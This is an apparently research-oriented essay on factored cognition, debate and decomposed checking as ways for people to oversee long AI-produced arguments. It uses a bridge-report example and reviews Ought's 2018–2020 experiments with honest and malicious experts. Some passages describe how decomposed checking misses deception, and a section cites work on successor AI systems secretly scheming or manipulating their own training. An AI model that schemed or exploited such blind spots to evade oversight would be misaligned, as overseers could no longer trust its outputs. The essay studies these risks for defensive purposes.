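The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is simpler and works for the same kinds of problem. The first debater divides its claim into parts and says which are true. The second can object that the conclusion depends too delicately on the parts, and the first loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise, the second picks a part at random, with a higher chance for parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part. The second debater needs to know how the parts support the conclusion, but not where the flaw is. A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ on each question, not just on average.

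The table gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a flaw in three arguments with three levels each.

| How each conclusion depends on its parts | Leaves | Chance that one check finds a flaw | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 parts must be true (the bridge report) | 64 | 1.6% | 61 |
| At least 3 of 5 parts must be true, and the debater claims all 5 | 125 | 22% | 12 |
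| A majority of 99 parts must be true, and the debater claims two thirds | 970,299 | about 1.6% | about 190 |

The middle row could describe a report that supports each claim with five separate lines of evidence, such as a calculation, a load test and the record of similar bridges. At least 27 of its 125 leaves must be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. The council would have to pay for the extra evidence, but could then check only a tenth of it.

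Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better. Any method needs at least 58 judgements of the bridge report's 64 passages to be right about the report 95% of the time. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning nobody can know what a person would say about a passage without asking. In practice, an opponent that understands bridges may recognise the wrong table at once, and then four judgements are enough. The limit applies when the opponent has no such insight, as with an obfuscated argument.

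Extra evidence, like extra checkers, helps less if it all fails for the same reason. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes pieces of evidence that each have the same small error rate but are always wrong together. If the load test and the calculation for the bridge rely on the same wrong drawing, they count as one line of evidence.

The proofs also assume that people never misjudge a leaf. If checkers are wrong 2% of the time, only 2% of sound arguments pass 190 checks without a false objection, so the council would again need second opinions. The proofs also assume that each leaf has a right answer that a person can give without seeing the rest of the tree.

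## Theory: what the checker of one subtask cannot see

Someone who sees only a page and a half of the bridge report can often tell whether the last sentence of that excerpt follows from the rest. It may be harder to tell whether the excerpt serves its purpose in the report, because that can depend on material that appears elsewhere or is missing altogether. Missing context can also mislead checkers about the excerpt itself, as in Ought's 2020 experiment, where people misread quotations they saw out of context. With a boundary error, by contrast, every passage deserves to pass, and this can happen in at least four ways.

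### How sound parts make a faulty whole

Dividing a task can hide its purpose from the people who check the parts. Suppose a passage in the cost chapter ranks possible repairs by price per year of extra life and puts repainting first. The arithmetic is right, so the checker passes it. But the council wants to know what it would cost to make the bridge carry heavier lorries, and repainting won't make it stronger. A checker who knows only that the chapter is about "the cost of repairs" can't tell that the ranking doesn't answer the council's question.

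Sometimes the split leaves out a step that the conclusion needs, so nobody checks it. The four chapters cover the steel, the traffic, the strength and the cost, but none covers the foundations, and the river may have washed away the gravel around one of the piers. The 64 passage checkers can't catch this omission because they can only judge the text that was written. The checker of the top join should object, since the conclusion doesn't follow from these four chapters alone, but would have to know enough about bridges to notice that the foundations are missing.

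Two parts can also rest on incompatible assumptions. The strength chapter might assume a thin asphalt surface, while the cost chapter assumes concrete because it lasts longer. Concrete is heavier here, so the strength calculations don't apply to the bridge in the cost estimate. *FActScore*, a method for checking AI-written text, has the same weakness because it splits a text into short facts and looks up each one separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that scores 100%, although it mixes facts about a man from American football with facts about a swimmer of the same name.

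Finally, a fact noted in one part may never reach the part where it matters. Suppose an inspector's note in the steel chapter mentions that two of the bearings, which let the bridge expand in hot weather, have seized. The passage is about corrosion, so its conclusion gives only the thickness of the steel. The person checking this passage sees the note but has no reason to think it matters, and the note never reaches the person checking the strength calculation, who would know that it does.

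*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mishaps in a review of a company's software subscriptions. The review has eight steps, from finding the contracts to recommending which ones to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easy to compare but hides that one annual contract renews automatically next week. A list based on the finance department's workbook leaves out subscriptions that employees paid for with their own cards. Cancelling a cheap, rarely used tool closes the budget gap but breaks a connection that another tool depends on. Whoever collects the usage data notices that most activity comes from service accounts, which other programs use, but counts only human logins, so a busy tool looks idle.

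Ritchie and colleagues use these examples to illustrate how AI agents lose track of long tasks, but they don't measure how often this happens. They also reconstructed one real office task that an agent had completed, which came to 53 tasks and subtasks on up to ten levels. Of these, 29 were leaves (tasks not split further), and 21 continued earlier work or combined its results.

### Measurements with AI systems

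Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how well automated checkers detect a misleading text made of true parts. They had a language model split each of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell them as if they had happened in the new order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, Amy goes out with John first, and this seems to have provoked the violence.

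When GPT-4o-mini checked the facts one at a time, it rated a faithful summary above a shuffled one about 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged the whole text, it managed 64.2%, which is better but still poor. The test is hard for piecewise checking by design, because splitting a text into a list of facts loses the order of events. The method proposed with the test still checks facts separately but also checks their order, and it beat earlier piecewise methods by more than 8%.

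In another small experiment, dividing the work moved errors towards the last step. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, had AI agents work out the value-added tax on 40 invented sales, five times each. The task had five steps, and the last one used all the earlier results to decide whether the supplier or the customer had to account for the tax. A single agent under a coordinating program got 72% of the cases right, five agents with one step each got 77%, and two arrangements in between got 83%, a lead too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. Agents that handled many steps tended to go wrong first in deciding which country's tax applied, whereas the five agents with one step each tended to go wrong at the last step. When Santos inserted one fabricated record in the correct format, every arrangement did worse, and performance fell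 most in those that divided the work most finely.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software together, lost context accounted for 75 of the problems, or 9.3%. In some of these cases, an agent never received all the requirements of the task.

Missing context can also make a checker too strict. *SheetMind* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that edit spreadsheets. An agent that checked one subtask at a time rejected correct intermediate steps because the later steps hadn't happened yet. But the system delivered a plausible but wrong file on only 24% of tasks when a manager agent split them up, compared with 35% without the manager. Most of the avoided errors became visible failures, such as a missing chart, and few became correct files.

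### When checking the parts is enough

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion for when splitting a claim into smaller claims is sure to preserve its truth. Software engineers have such criteria for programs. Two components with a thousand possible states each can be in up to a million states together, and each additional component multiplies that number again. Engineers therefore try to prove something about each component separately and deduce from these proofs that the whole program works as intended.

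*Assume-guarantee reasoning* does this when the components depend on each other. For each component, the engineer proves that if the others do A (the assumption), this one does G (the guarantee). In the bridge example, the steel chapter might guarantee that the beams are at least 9 millimetres thick everywhere, without relying on any other chapter. The strength chapter might then guarantee that the beams can carry a forty-tonne lorry, assuming that they are at least 9 millimetres thick. If both guarantees hold, the beams can carry the lorry, and nobody has to read both chapters to know this.

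For this to work in general, whenever one part makes an assumption, another part has to guarantee it. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* shows that a single unsupported assumption makes the reasoning invalid. The remedy is to repeat the assumption in the conclusion. For example, if no chapter shows that the foundations are sound, the report can only conclude that the bridge will carry the lorries if the foundations are sound.

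The parts also mustn't support each other in a circle. Suppose the traffic chapter leaves out lorries over forty tonnes because the strength chapter lists the bridge as closed to them, and the strength chapter lists it as closed only because the traffic chapter includes none. Each chapter is right if the other is, but neither shows that anyone will keep the heavier lorries off the bridge. Maier's counterexample has the same form. Each of two components can be guaranteed to have a property if the other has it, and both guarantees are true even if neither component has the property.

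Some circular guarantees are harmless. Suppose two programs exchange messages, and each guarantees that its next message will have the right format if every message it has received so far did. Neither program can be the first to break the format, so every message has the right format. Abd Elkader et al. (2015) use a similar inductive argument in their rule for two components with guarantees g₁ and g₂.

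Their rule also requires the engineer to show that g₁ and g₂ together imply the specification, the property the whole program should have. In the bridge report, this step should reveal the missing chapter on foundations and the cost chapter that answers the wrong question. The incompatible road surfaces should show up earlier, when someone looks for the part that guarantees the asphalt. The seized bearings show up only if the strength chapter includes working bearings among its stated assumptions.

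In software, engineers write assumptions and specifications in a formal language, so a computer can check whether they fit together. An engineering report may leave many of its assumptions unstated, and the specification may be one sentence in the minutes of a council meeting. Even in software, local checks have limits, because a circular rule needs an extra condition to rule out invalid circular arguments, and checking that condition may require examining both components at once. Maier proves that, in all but very simple settings, a circular rule that never requires examining both together either allows some false conclusions or cannot prove some true ones.

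Finding the right assumptions also takes work. Abd Elkader et al. say that the manual effort of defining them has held back the use of circular rules. *You assume, we guarantee*, which draws lessons from several case studies, reports that success depends critically on constructing suitable abstractions (simplified descriptions of the components).

### The cost of restoring context

If nobody has written the assumptions down, the council can give the checkers more to read. The table shows how much reading this would take for the 64 passages, not counting the joins.

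| What each checker of a passage reads | Pages read in total | Pairs of passages that someone reads together |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | 100 | 0 |
| The passage and a two-page summary of the report | 228 | 0 |
| The whole section | 400 | 96 |
| The whole chapter | 1,600 | 480 |
| The whole report | 6,400 | 2,016 |

Even the two-page summaries more than double the reading. Whoever writes the summary also has to guess what 64 people will need, and would probably leave out the seized bearings. The council could instead let checkers look things up in the full report, which adds reading only when they do. But the person who checks the passage on corrosion has no reason to look anything up.

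Checking the passages against each other would take even more work, because 64 passages form 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs that might conflict. At five minutes per pair, that is 168 hours, compared with seven hours for the 85 judgements in the tree. If the council divides every passage into four again, there are four times as many leaves but about sixteen times as many pairs (32,640). Some conflicts may involve three passages, and 64 passages can form 41,664 groups of three.

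The joins are meant to make all this unnecessary, since any two passages come together at some join. But 1,536 of the 2,016 pairs come together only at the top, where the checker reads just the conclusions of the four chapters. That checker can notice the clash between asphalt and concrete only if both details survive in the conclusions of their passages, sections and chapters. If each conclusion keeps such a detail 90% of the time, independently of the others, both reach the top only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Longer conclusions would keep more details but give the checkers of the joins more to read.

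An approach that takes less work is based on assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose the report's author lists three one-line assumptions for each passage. A single engineer could read all 192 lines, about five pages, and look for assumptions that contradict each other or lack support. This adds little reading, but the list includes only assumptions that the author was aware of making.

All of these methods take less work when the parts have little to do with each other. How much context a checker needs therefore depends largely on where the council divides the task.

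### Wentworth's case that good divisions are hard to find

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people are generally bad at finding such divisions. He argued this in a 2022 forum post, which he called a rant and warned was harsher than his considered opinion. He mainly criticised the enormous tree of helpers behind iterated amplification, which he calls an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that, unlike in a real bureaucracy, everyone in the tree would be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. He thinks organisations struggle because coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce.

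Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary working life, although he also cites one of Ought's experiments. When a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also an expert on contracts would write a much better one than the two would together. He has also seen product designers do far better when they can program than when they have to explain what they want to a programmer. Businesses would profit from solving this problem, which has existed for centuries, but he sees no good general solution.

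Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as work on a production line. But a method that keeps splitting problems has to find a good division every time, and a single subproblem that people can't divide may spoil the result. A commenter who had worked in many engineering teams agreed, saying that ten people can design something better than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they understand much of each other's work. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. The commenter said a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never get that far.

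Others found Wentworth too pessimistic. One pointed out that start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator tend to be worth more when they have more employees, and that the benefit often comes from dividing the work. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can do more than one because they put in a hundred times the hours. Amplification, however, needs them to succeed when nobody does a large part of the thinking.

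Wei Dai argued that economic theories attribute most of the inefficiency in organisations to people's different interests, so it should largely disappear if everyone has the same goal. Wentworth said that the start-ups of about twenty people where he had worked did seem to share a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where people trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that everyone would pay the house for the risk they took. This participant thought the difficulty had been finding out how much things burdened other people, which is hard even when everyone is honest.

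Rohin Shah gave reasons why a tree of AI systems could do better than a human organisation. Copies of one model would have less office politics, and developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it for every copy. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that proposals should then focus on those procedures, which should be tested on people. Shah also expected a vastly larger tree to have strategies that no human bureaucracy has. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

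Shah's points are less helpful for human oversight. The council's 64 checkers aren't copies of each other, and each would have to learn the elaborate procedure. But Wentworth's evidence is mostly about producing work, which is harder to divide than checking. The designer of a laser system has to think of changing the algorithm, while the checker of a finished design only has to decide whether it works. His argument applies to checking when the division separates facts that need to be considered together, as with the bearings, but we can't infer from it how often that happens.

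### Judgements that stay disputed

Even a good division may leave questions that people can't settle. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue this about plans to have AI systems research whether their successors are safe. The research would produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment is to the next system when it was done on a different model that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole estimate.

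The bridge report could raise a similar question, because engineers might disagree about whether the forty points at which the inspectors measured the steel are enough for such an old bridge. The council can split the question into how many points there were, where they were and how old the steel is. Anyone can look up these facts, but somebody still has to weigh them. If the council takes the majority view of three engineers, the answer may depend on which three it asks.

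According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods such as amplification and debate assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They think dividing a task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question whether this is true of AI safety research.

They also expect problems when the parts are combined, because errors in different parts can have a common cause. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Even if each paper's uncertainty estimate is correct, the overall estimate can still be far too confident.

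Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper alone would halve the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. If the papers all repeat the same evidence, they count as one, and the probability would fall only to about 33%.

Comparing the papers in pairs might not reveal the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, groups of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated. For example, if we toss two fair coins, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other, or whether the two match, but if we know both results, we know whether they match. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If the next system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside may fail at once.

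People could make the join easier by basing the estimate on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever selected the papers, which might be another AI system. Bowkis and colleagues support these points with arguments but no experimental results. They suggest testing new methods on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, including tasks whose parts are correlated in complicated ways.

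## Ought's experiments in solving and judging by parts, 2018–2019

Dividing a task can go wrong in many ways, but we can't learn from arguments alone how often it will. Ought tried to find out by giving people real questions in pieces. As of July 2018, it had done only informal tests with a single user (Ought, 2018). By October 2019, it had run three sets of experiments with groups. People produced answers in two of them, Mosaic and Relay, and judged answers that others had written in the third. Ought described Mosaic and Relay as exploratory, meaning that they were intended to teach it how to run such experiments, not to settle whether factored cognition works.

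### Reading questions in 90-second turns

Mosaic was a web app for building task trees. Participants saw one *workspace* at a time, a page with a single question on it. They could answer the question or write subquestions, which went to other participants in their own workspaces. When the subanswers came back, a participant used them to answer the question that had prompted them.

A scheduling program assigned the work. It kept two people from opening the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the main questions, and made sure people finished subquestions before the questions that depended on them. Ought had originally wanted a person to do this, but it turned out to be harder than expected. Splitting the work among even ten people thus added the job of coordinating them.

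Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI safety) and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 person-hours in total, including discussions of strategy. Stuhlmüller confirmed that people in Ought's early experiments knew the research behind them, so they were presumably better at dividing questions, and keener to make the method work, than most people.

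In all but one session, the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way.

Ought doesn't say whether "one to two hours" means elapsed time or the participants' combined time. If it means combined time, dividing a question multiplied the labour by about 12, and each question took 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds. If it means elapsed time, and seven people worked on nothing else, each question took 7 to 14 hours of labour. The second session fits the lower estimate better, because its participants worked on five questions in an hour. Even with ten people, that is an average of no more than two hours of labour per question.

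The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought blamed the one-hour limit and thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. That may be right, since SAT questions aren't very hard, but Ought didn't test it in these sessions.

Participants spent some of their time on decisions that a person reading a text alone doesn't have to make. Each workspace had a time budget, and anyone who wrote a subquestion had to give it part of that budget. When participants couldn't make good use of their time, they had to decide whether to use it up or return it. They collected proposals for rules about this, but by the end of the year they still weren't following any consistently.

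### Limiting what people read instead of how long they think

Ought concluded that the 90-second limit might have made the problem unnecessarily hard. The limit forced people to divide their questions, but it also made them frantic. Participants might have given bad answers because they lacked context or because they ran out of time, and the results look the same in both cases.

The organisation therefore became more interested in limiting how much people could read and write, for example by letting them read up to 400 characters and write up to 400 in each workspace. People could then think for as long as they liked about the little they saw. This is a better test of lost context, although it gives less control over how much reasoning goes into each step. It also seems closer to what the council's checkers do, since they get a page and a half of the bridge report but don't have to judge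 it in 90 seconds.

Ought also added *oracles*, participants with unlimited time and all the background information. An oracle could answer a subquestion directly, which made the subtree below it unnecessary. Suppose a group is working out whether the writer of a passage approves of a new law, and one subquestion is what the third paragraph says about the law's cost. Everyone agrees that people could answer this in small pieces, so the researchers would learn little from watching them do it for twenty minutes. Instead, an oracle reads the paragraph and answers, and the others work on the parts that might be harder to divide.

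This makes experiments feasible, but the results depend on the researchers' guesses about which parts are easy. If a group with oracles gets the right answer, we know the remaining steps worked when the answers from below were good. We don't know whether people without context would have supplied equally good answers, and the total no longer includes the hours they would have needed.

Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions from Mosaic, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to answer SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought these questions probably hadn't tested the hardest part of the problem.

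### Programming in relay

In Relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought in the autumn of 2018, people could organise their work however they wanted, instead of having to arrange it as a tree as they did in Mosaic. A programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor. The next programmer took over the notes and the code for another ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer or people stopped taking turns. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

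According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, which took about 47 hours. They solved four.

Players in Relay solved four of the 40 puzzles, but most puzzles didn't get much work. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve one, and the average puzzle in Relay got 70 minutes in total. Fifteen had fewer than five attempts, so it would not be surprising if those stayed unsolved. Another puzzle counted as a failure because the answer was off by a hundred-millionth.

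The longest chain is more informative, because 41 players spent nearly seven hours on it. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program was still wrong when the last player finished. All the players could see that line and the global context they needed to recognise the mistake, but ten minutes wasn't enough time to understand both the puzzle and a fairly complicated program.

Other players had similar trouble. One sometimes opened a ten-page document about everything that earlier players had tried, with no clear next step, and spent the whole ten-minute turn reading. The same player did best when somebody had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which requires no knowledge of the puzzle. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes or mark the parts that others could skip, and Ought thought it helped to spend part of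 a turn preparing the next player's. This is sensible, but it means that some of the work in a divided task goes into coordination.

It is hard to say how much of the failure came from dividing the work. Ought points out that players varied greatly in skill, and some couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. Most took part only a few times, but they needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in good order instead of racing for the answer. They were also mostly strangers, so they couldn't be sure the code they inherited was right, and sometimes it wasn't.

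The experiments had no comparison group of similar people who worked on the same puzzles alone. The organisers eventually concluded that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than by themselves, but they hadn't compared the two rigorously. They tried to address some of these problems with regular teams, then set the project aside.

### Why Ought moved from producing answers to judging them

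Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019 partly because experts may already have good answers and checking is often easier than doing. It gave two more reasons, which came from the experiments and from thinking about how to train models.

One reason Ought moved to factored evaluation was the size of the trees. For any interesting task, people needed an extremely large tree to produce the answer in pieces. Oracles could take over the easy subtrees, but somebody would have to decide which ones were easy. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a subtree where the method fails. An experiment in which well-informed people supply answers and an adversary looks for the weak point is already close to factored evaluation, so it made sense to switch completely.

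The other reason was that a demonstration isn't enough to train a model that can't copy it exactly. Suppose people produce a good summary of a chapter by dividing the work, and the model then writes a different one. Developers can't tell from the people's version whether the model's is slightly worse, much worse or just as good. Factored evaluation gives them a way to measure the difference, because they can use the choice between two answers directly as a reward.

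Ought also tried to automate some of the participants' work. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system looked up the subquestions on Google, combined the results, and answered about 30% of such questions correctly. On numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model divided the question as a person did only 15% of the time.

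### One honest expert and one malicious expert

The new experiments were games about a text, often an album review from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters of the review, about a hundred words. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other gave a wrong answer meant to sound right, and the judge didn't know which was which.

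The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, again one honestly and one not, and a different judge, who could also ask questions, decided which answer to believe. The process ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking anything. The experts could lie about almost everything, but they couldn't invent quotations or lie about where in the text they came from.

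In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller used the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The two experts have read the Wikipedia article about it, but the judge hasn't. The question is whether, according to the article, the plan could have worked. One expert answers that it had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to somebody who has never heard of the project.

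The judge asks for the best argument for one answer over the other, and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of the same material. That seems to support the more optimistic answer, so the judge asks how strong the argument is. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains that a new judge sees only this question and the experts' two answers to it. One expert calls the argument strong, and the other says there are claims that refute it.

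The second judge can't tell who is right either, and divides the question again, into whether the programme's makers doubted that the method would work for a full-size ship and whether such doubts would defeat the argument. On the first, each expert quotes the article. One quotes a passage about the material turning out to be bulletproof. The other quotes a passage about the makers building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A judge who knows nothing else about the project can now choose easily between the experts.

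The results then go back up to the first judge, who learns that the makers did have doubts, that a small boat is weak evidence about a huge ship, and that the argument should get little weight. This doesn't yet prove that the plan had fundamental problems. The first judge can still ask more questions, and would be wise to ask about the arguments for the other answer.

A quotation can settle the experts' disagreement in this example. Other disagreements are harder to settle because a genuine quotation can still mislead. If the text were an album review, a malicious expert could quote a sentence of praise that refers to the band's previous record. The honest expert would have to supply the sentence before it, and that sentence would have to fit within the judge's 650 characters.

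Stuhlmüller told the audience that it had taken about six months to arrive at this design. Ought told the malicious expert to write something plausible that anyone who had read the whole article would clearly recognise as wrong, and told the honest expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. Ought rewarded only the malicious expert for winning and relied on the honest expert to do the right thing. The game therefore tested whether judges could recognise an honest answer, but not whether the prospect of a reward would make an expert honest, which is what matters if developers use the verdicts to train a model.

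Another difficulty is that people may not be very good at deceiving, so judges who beat an unimaginative liar might still lose to a more capable one. Rohin Shah notes in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that Ought gave the malicious experts many advantages for this reason.

The 2019 experiments with this game also provided hardly any evidence about judges who lack expertise. The judges knew less than the experts only because they hadn't read the text, and they could understand any sentence they were shown. A town councillor who reads a quotation from a strength calculation may not understand it. Ought planned to widen the gap later, with experts who had read whole books or who knew a technical subject.

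### Two months without a verdict

Ought found that the trees became too large in this game as well. If every judge down to the third level below the original question is reached by using all six questions at each level, the tree needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. Most trees were presumably much smaller, but one, which Ought called an extreme example, went on for more than two months without producing an answer to the original question. By then it had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 participants.

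That tree had only 43 questions, counting the original one, about half as many as the judgements in the council's tree. But each needed two experts as well as a judge, which probably explains why there were about four and a half assignments per question. The council's 64 passages already exist, so 64 people could check them on the same afternoon, whereas a judge in Ought's game may have to wait for an answer before knowing what to ask next, and that answer may itself depend on a chain of other judges. The participants completed only about three assignments a day, so most of the two months was probably spent waiting.

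In response, Ought introduced a rule called *Most Interesting Branch*. The two experts agreed on one path through the tree, and each accepted the other's answers to everything off that path. As in debate, this greatly reduces the number of judges needed, from 259 to four with three levels of subquestions. But the choice of path then matters a lot, because an honest expert who concedes the wrong question may have no other chance to expose the lie.

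The unfinished tree gives a lower limit on the work required, since people did 195 assignments and would have needed more. It is also a kind of failure for anyone who has to act on the result. A council that still had no verdict after two months would have to decide without one or leave the bridge as it is.

The judges might still have picked the honest expert, so an unfinished tree shouldn't be counted as a wrong answer. It also doesn't prove that the question needed so many parts, since the judges may have asked unhelpful questions. The same goes for the SAT questions that groups abandoned after an hour and the puzzles that got only three or four turns in Relay. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known.

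Leaving these cases out would also bias the success rate toward easier questions. Suppose 20 trees start, and only the 8 easiest finish, 7 of them with the right answer. A success rate of 7 out of 8 looks good, but it omits the 12 harder trees, and the method is meant for difficult questions. With Most Interesting Branch, more trees reach a verdict, but those verdicts are evidence about the single-path rule, not the full tree.

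### Mistakes and missing strategies

Judges sometimes lost through simple error rather than because a clever lie fooled them. Even skilled participants occasionally misread a question or a passage and chose the wrong answer by accident. Ought decided it would need ensembling, or combining several people's answers to the same question, which multiplies the work again.

Ought had also hoped that people would discover good ways of dividing questions by playing the game and trying to win. This mostly didn't happen. Participants found tricks that suited the rules or the style of Pitchfork reviews, but Ought wanted methods that would also work for other questions. It came to think that a few people had to work full-time on finding such methods, preferably people with some background in probability and logic.

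The more general ideas included having the experts split their answers into separate claims with evidence for each, and asking them how likely each answer was to be better. A judge could also ask the experts for a procedure for deciding between them, and then follow it. Or each expert could write a complete argument at the start, in a standard format, so that judges could check its parts. Ought thought none of these was sufficient by itself.

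In October 2019, Ought said it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. It published no success rate for the game, so there is no figure to compare with chance or with judges who read the whole text. Shah saw distinct progress since the previous update, but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support big conclusions.

In 2022, Ought said that across its early work, choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. A success would also have been hard to generalize from, because a way of judging album reviews might not work for anything else.

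Ought's immediate response in 2019 was to make the experiments smaller. Its staff would design the strategies themselves and start with one-layer trees, to see whether people carried out a single step correctly before adding more layers. The next study, which Ought published in January 2020, therefore gave each participant one step of an argument that an expert had already written out.

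## Ought's 2020 test of judging arguments one step at a time

In the 2019 game, judges chose what to ask, and some of their questions led to trees that nobody finished. For its next experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought had experts write out the whole argument beforehand. The judges only had to say whether a single step was sound.

### How the experiment worked

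An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was either true or false. The same expert then built a *claim tree* to support the claim, even if it was false. The claim was at the root, with several subclaims below it and quotations from the review below each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which were quotations meant to undermine each step, for instance by showing that a supporting quotation meant something else in context.

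Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree. Some judged a join, which consisted of the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others judged a leaf, which was one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. All the judges gave a probability and a written explanation.

Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, which measures how well people can guess. At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. Depth 2 was the full tree. Because a depth-1 argument has only one step, comparing depths 1 and 2 tests whether dividing an argument helps. No judge saw a whole depth-2 tree at once, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy people lost by seeing the steps separately.

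The experts built 51 trees, and Ought analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. The root claim was true in 24 of them and false in 25. There were 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average and took about 32 judgements, while a depth-1 tree took about seven. Anyone could have read one of these reviews in a few minutes, so the method saved no work here. The reviews stood in for texts too long or difficult for a judge to read.

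### Turning probabilities into a verdict

Ought combined the judgements of each step into one score by taking a chosen percentile. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step counted as valid if its score was above a chosen threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree was valid.

The results depend on the choice of percentile and threshold. Ought cared most about *precision*, the share of accepted claims that were true, because it considered accepting a false claim the worse mistake. *Recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right. For each depth, Ought looked for the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

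| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of 49, but this makes little difference. More importantly, Ought chose these settings after seeing the data and then measured performance on the same trees. This can inflate the results, as the first column shows. Judges at depth 0 knew nothing about the review, and their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. The search still found settings with perfect precision, because those settings accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

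Other settings at depth 2 did worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision was 0.60, recall 0.50 and accuracy 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, hardly better than the 0.51 from calling every claim false. With the first percentile and a threshold of 29%, a setting close to the best one, accuracy was 0.67. Ought found that few combinations gave both high precision and high accuracy. The precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to almost 1, and that does not account for the fitting.

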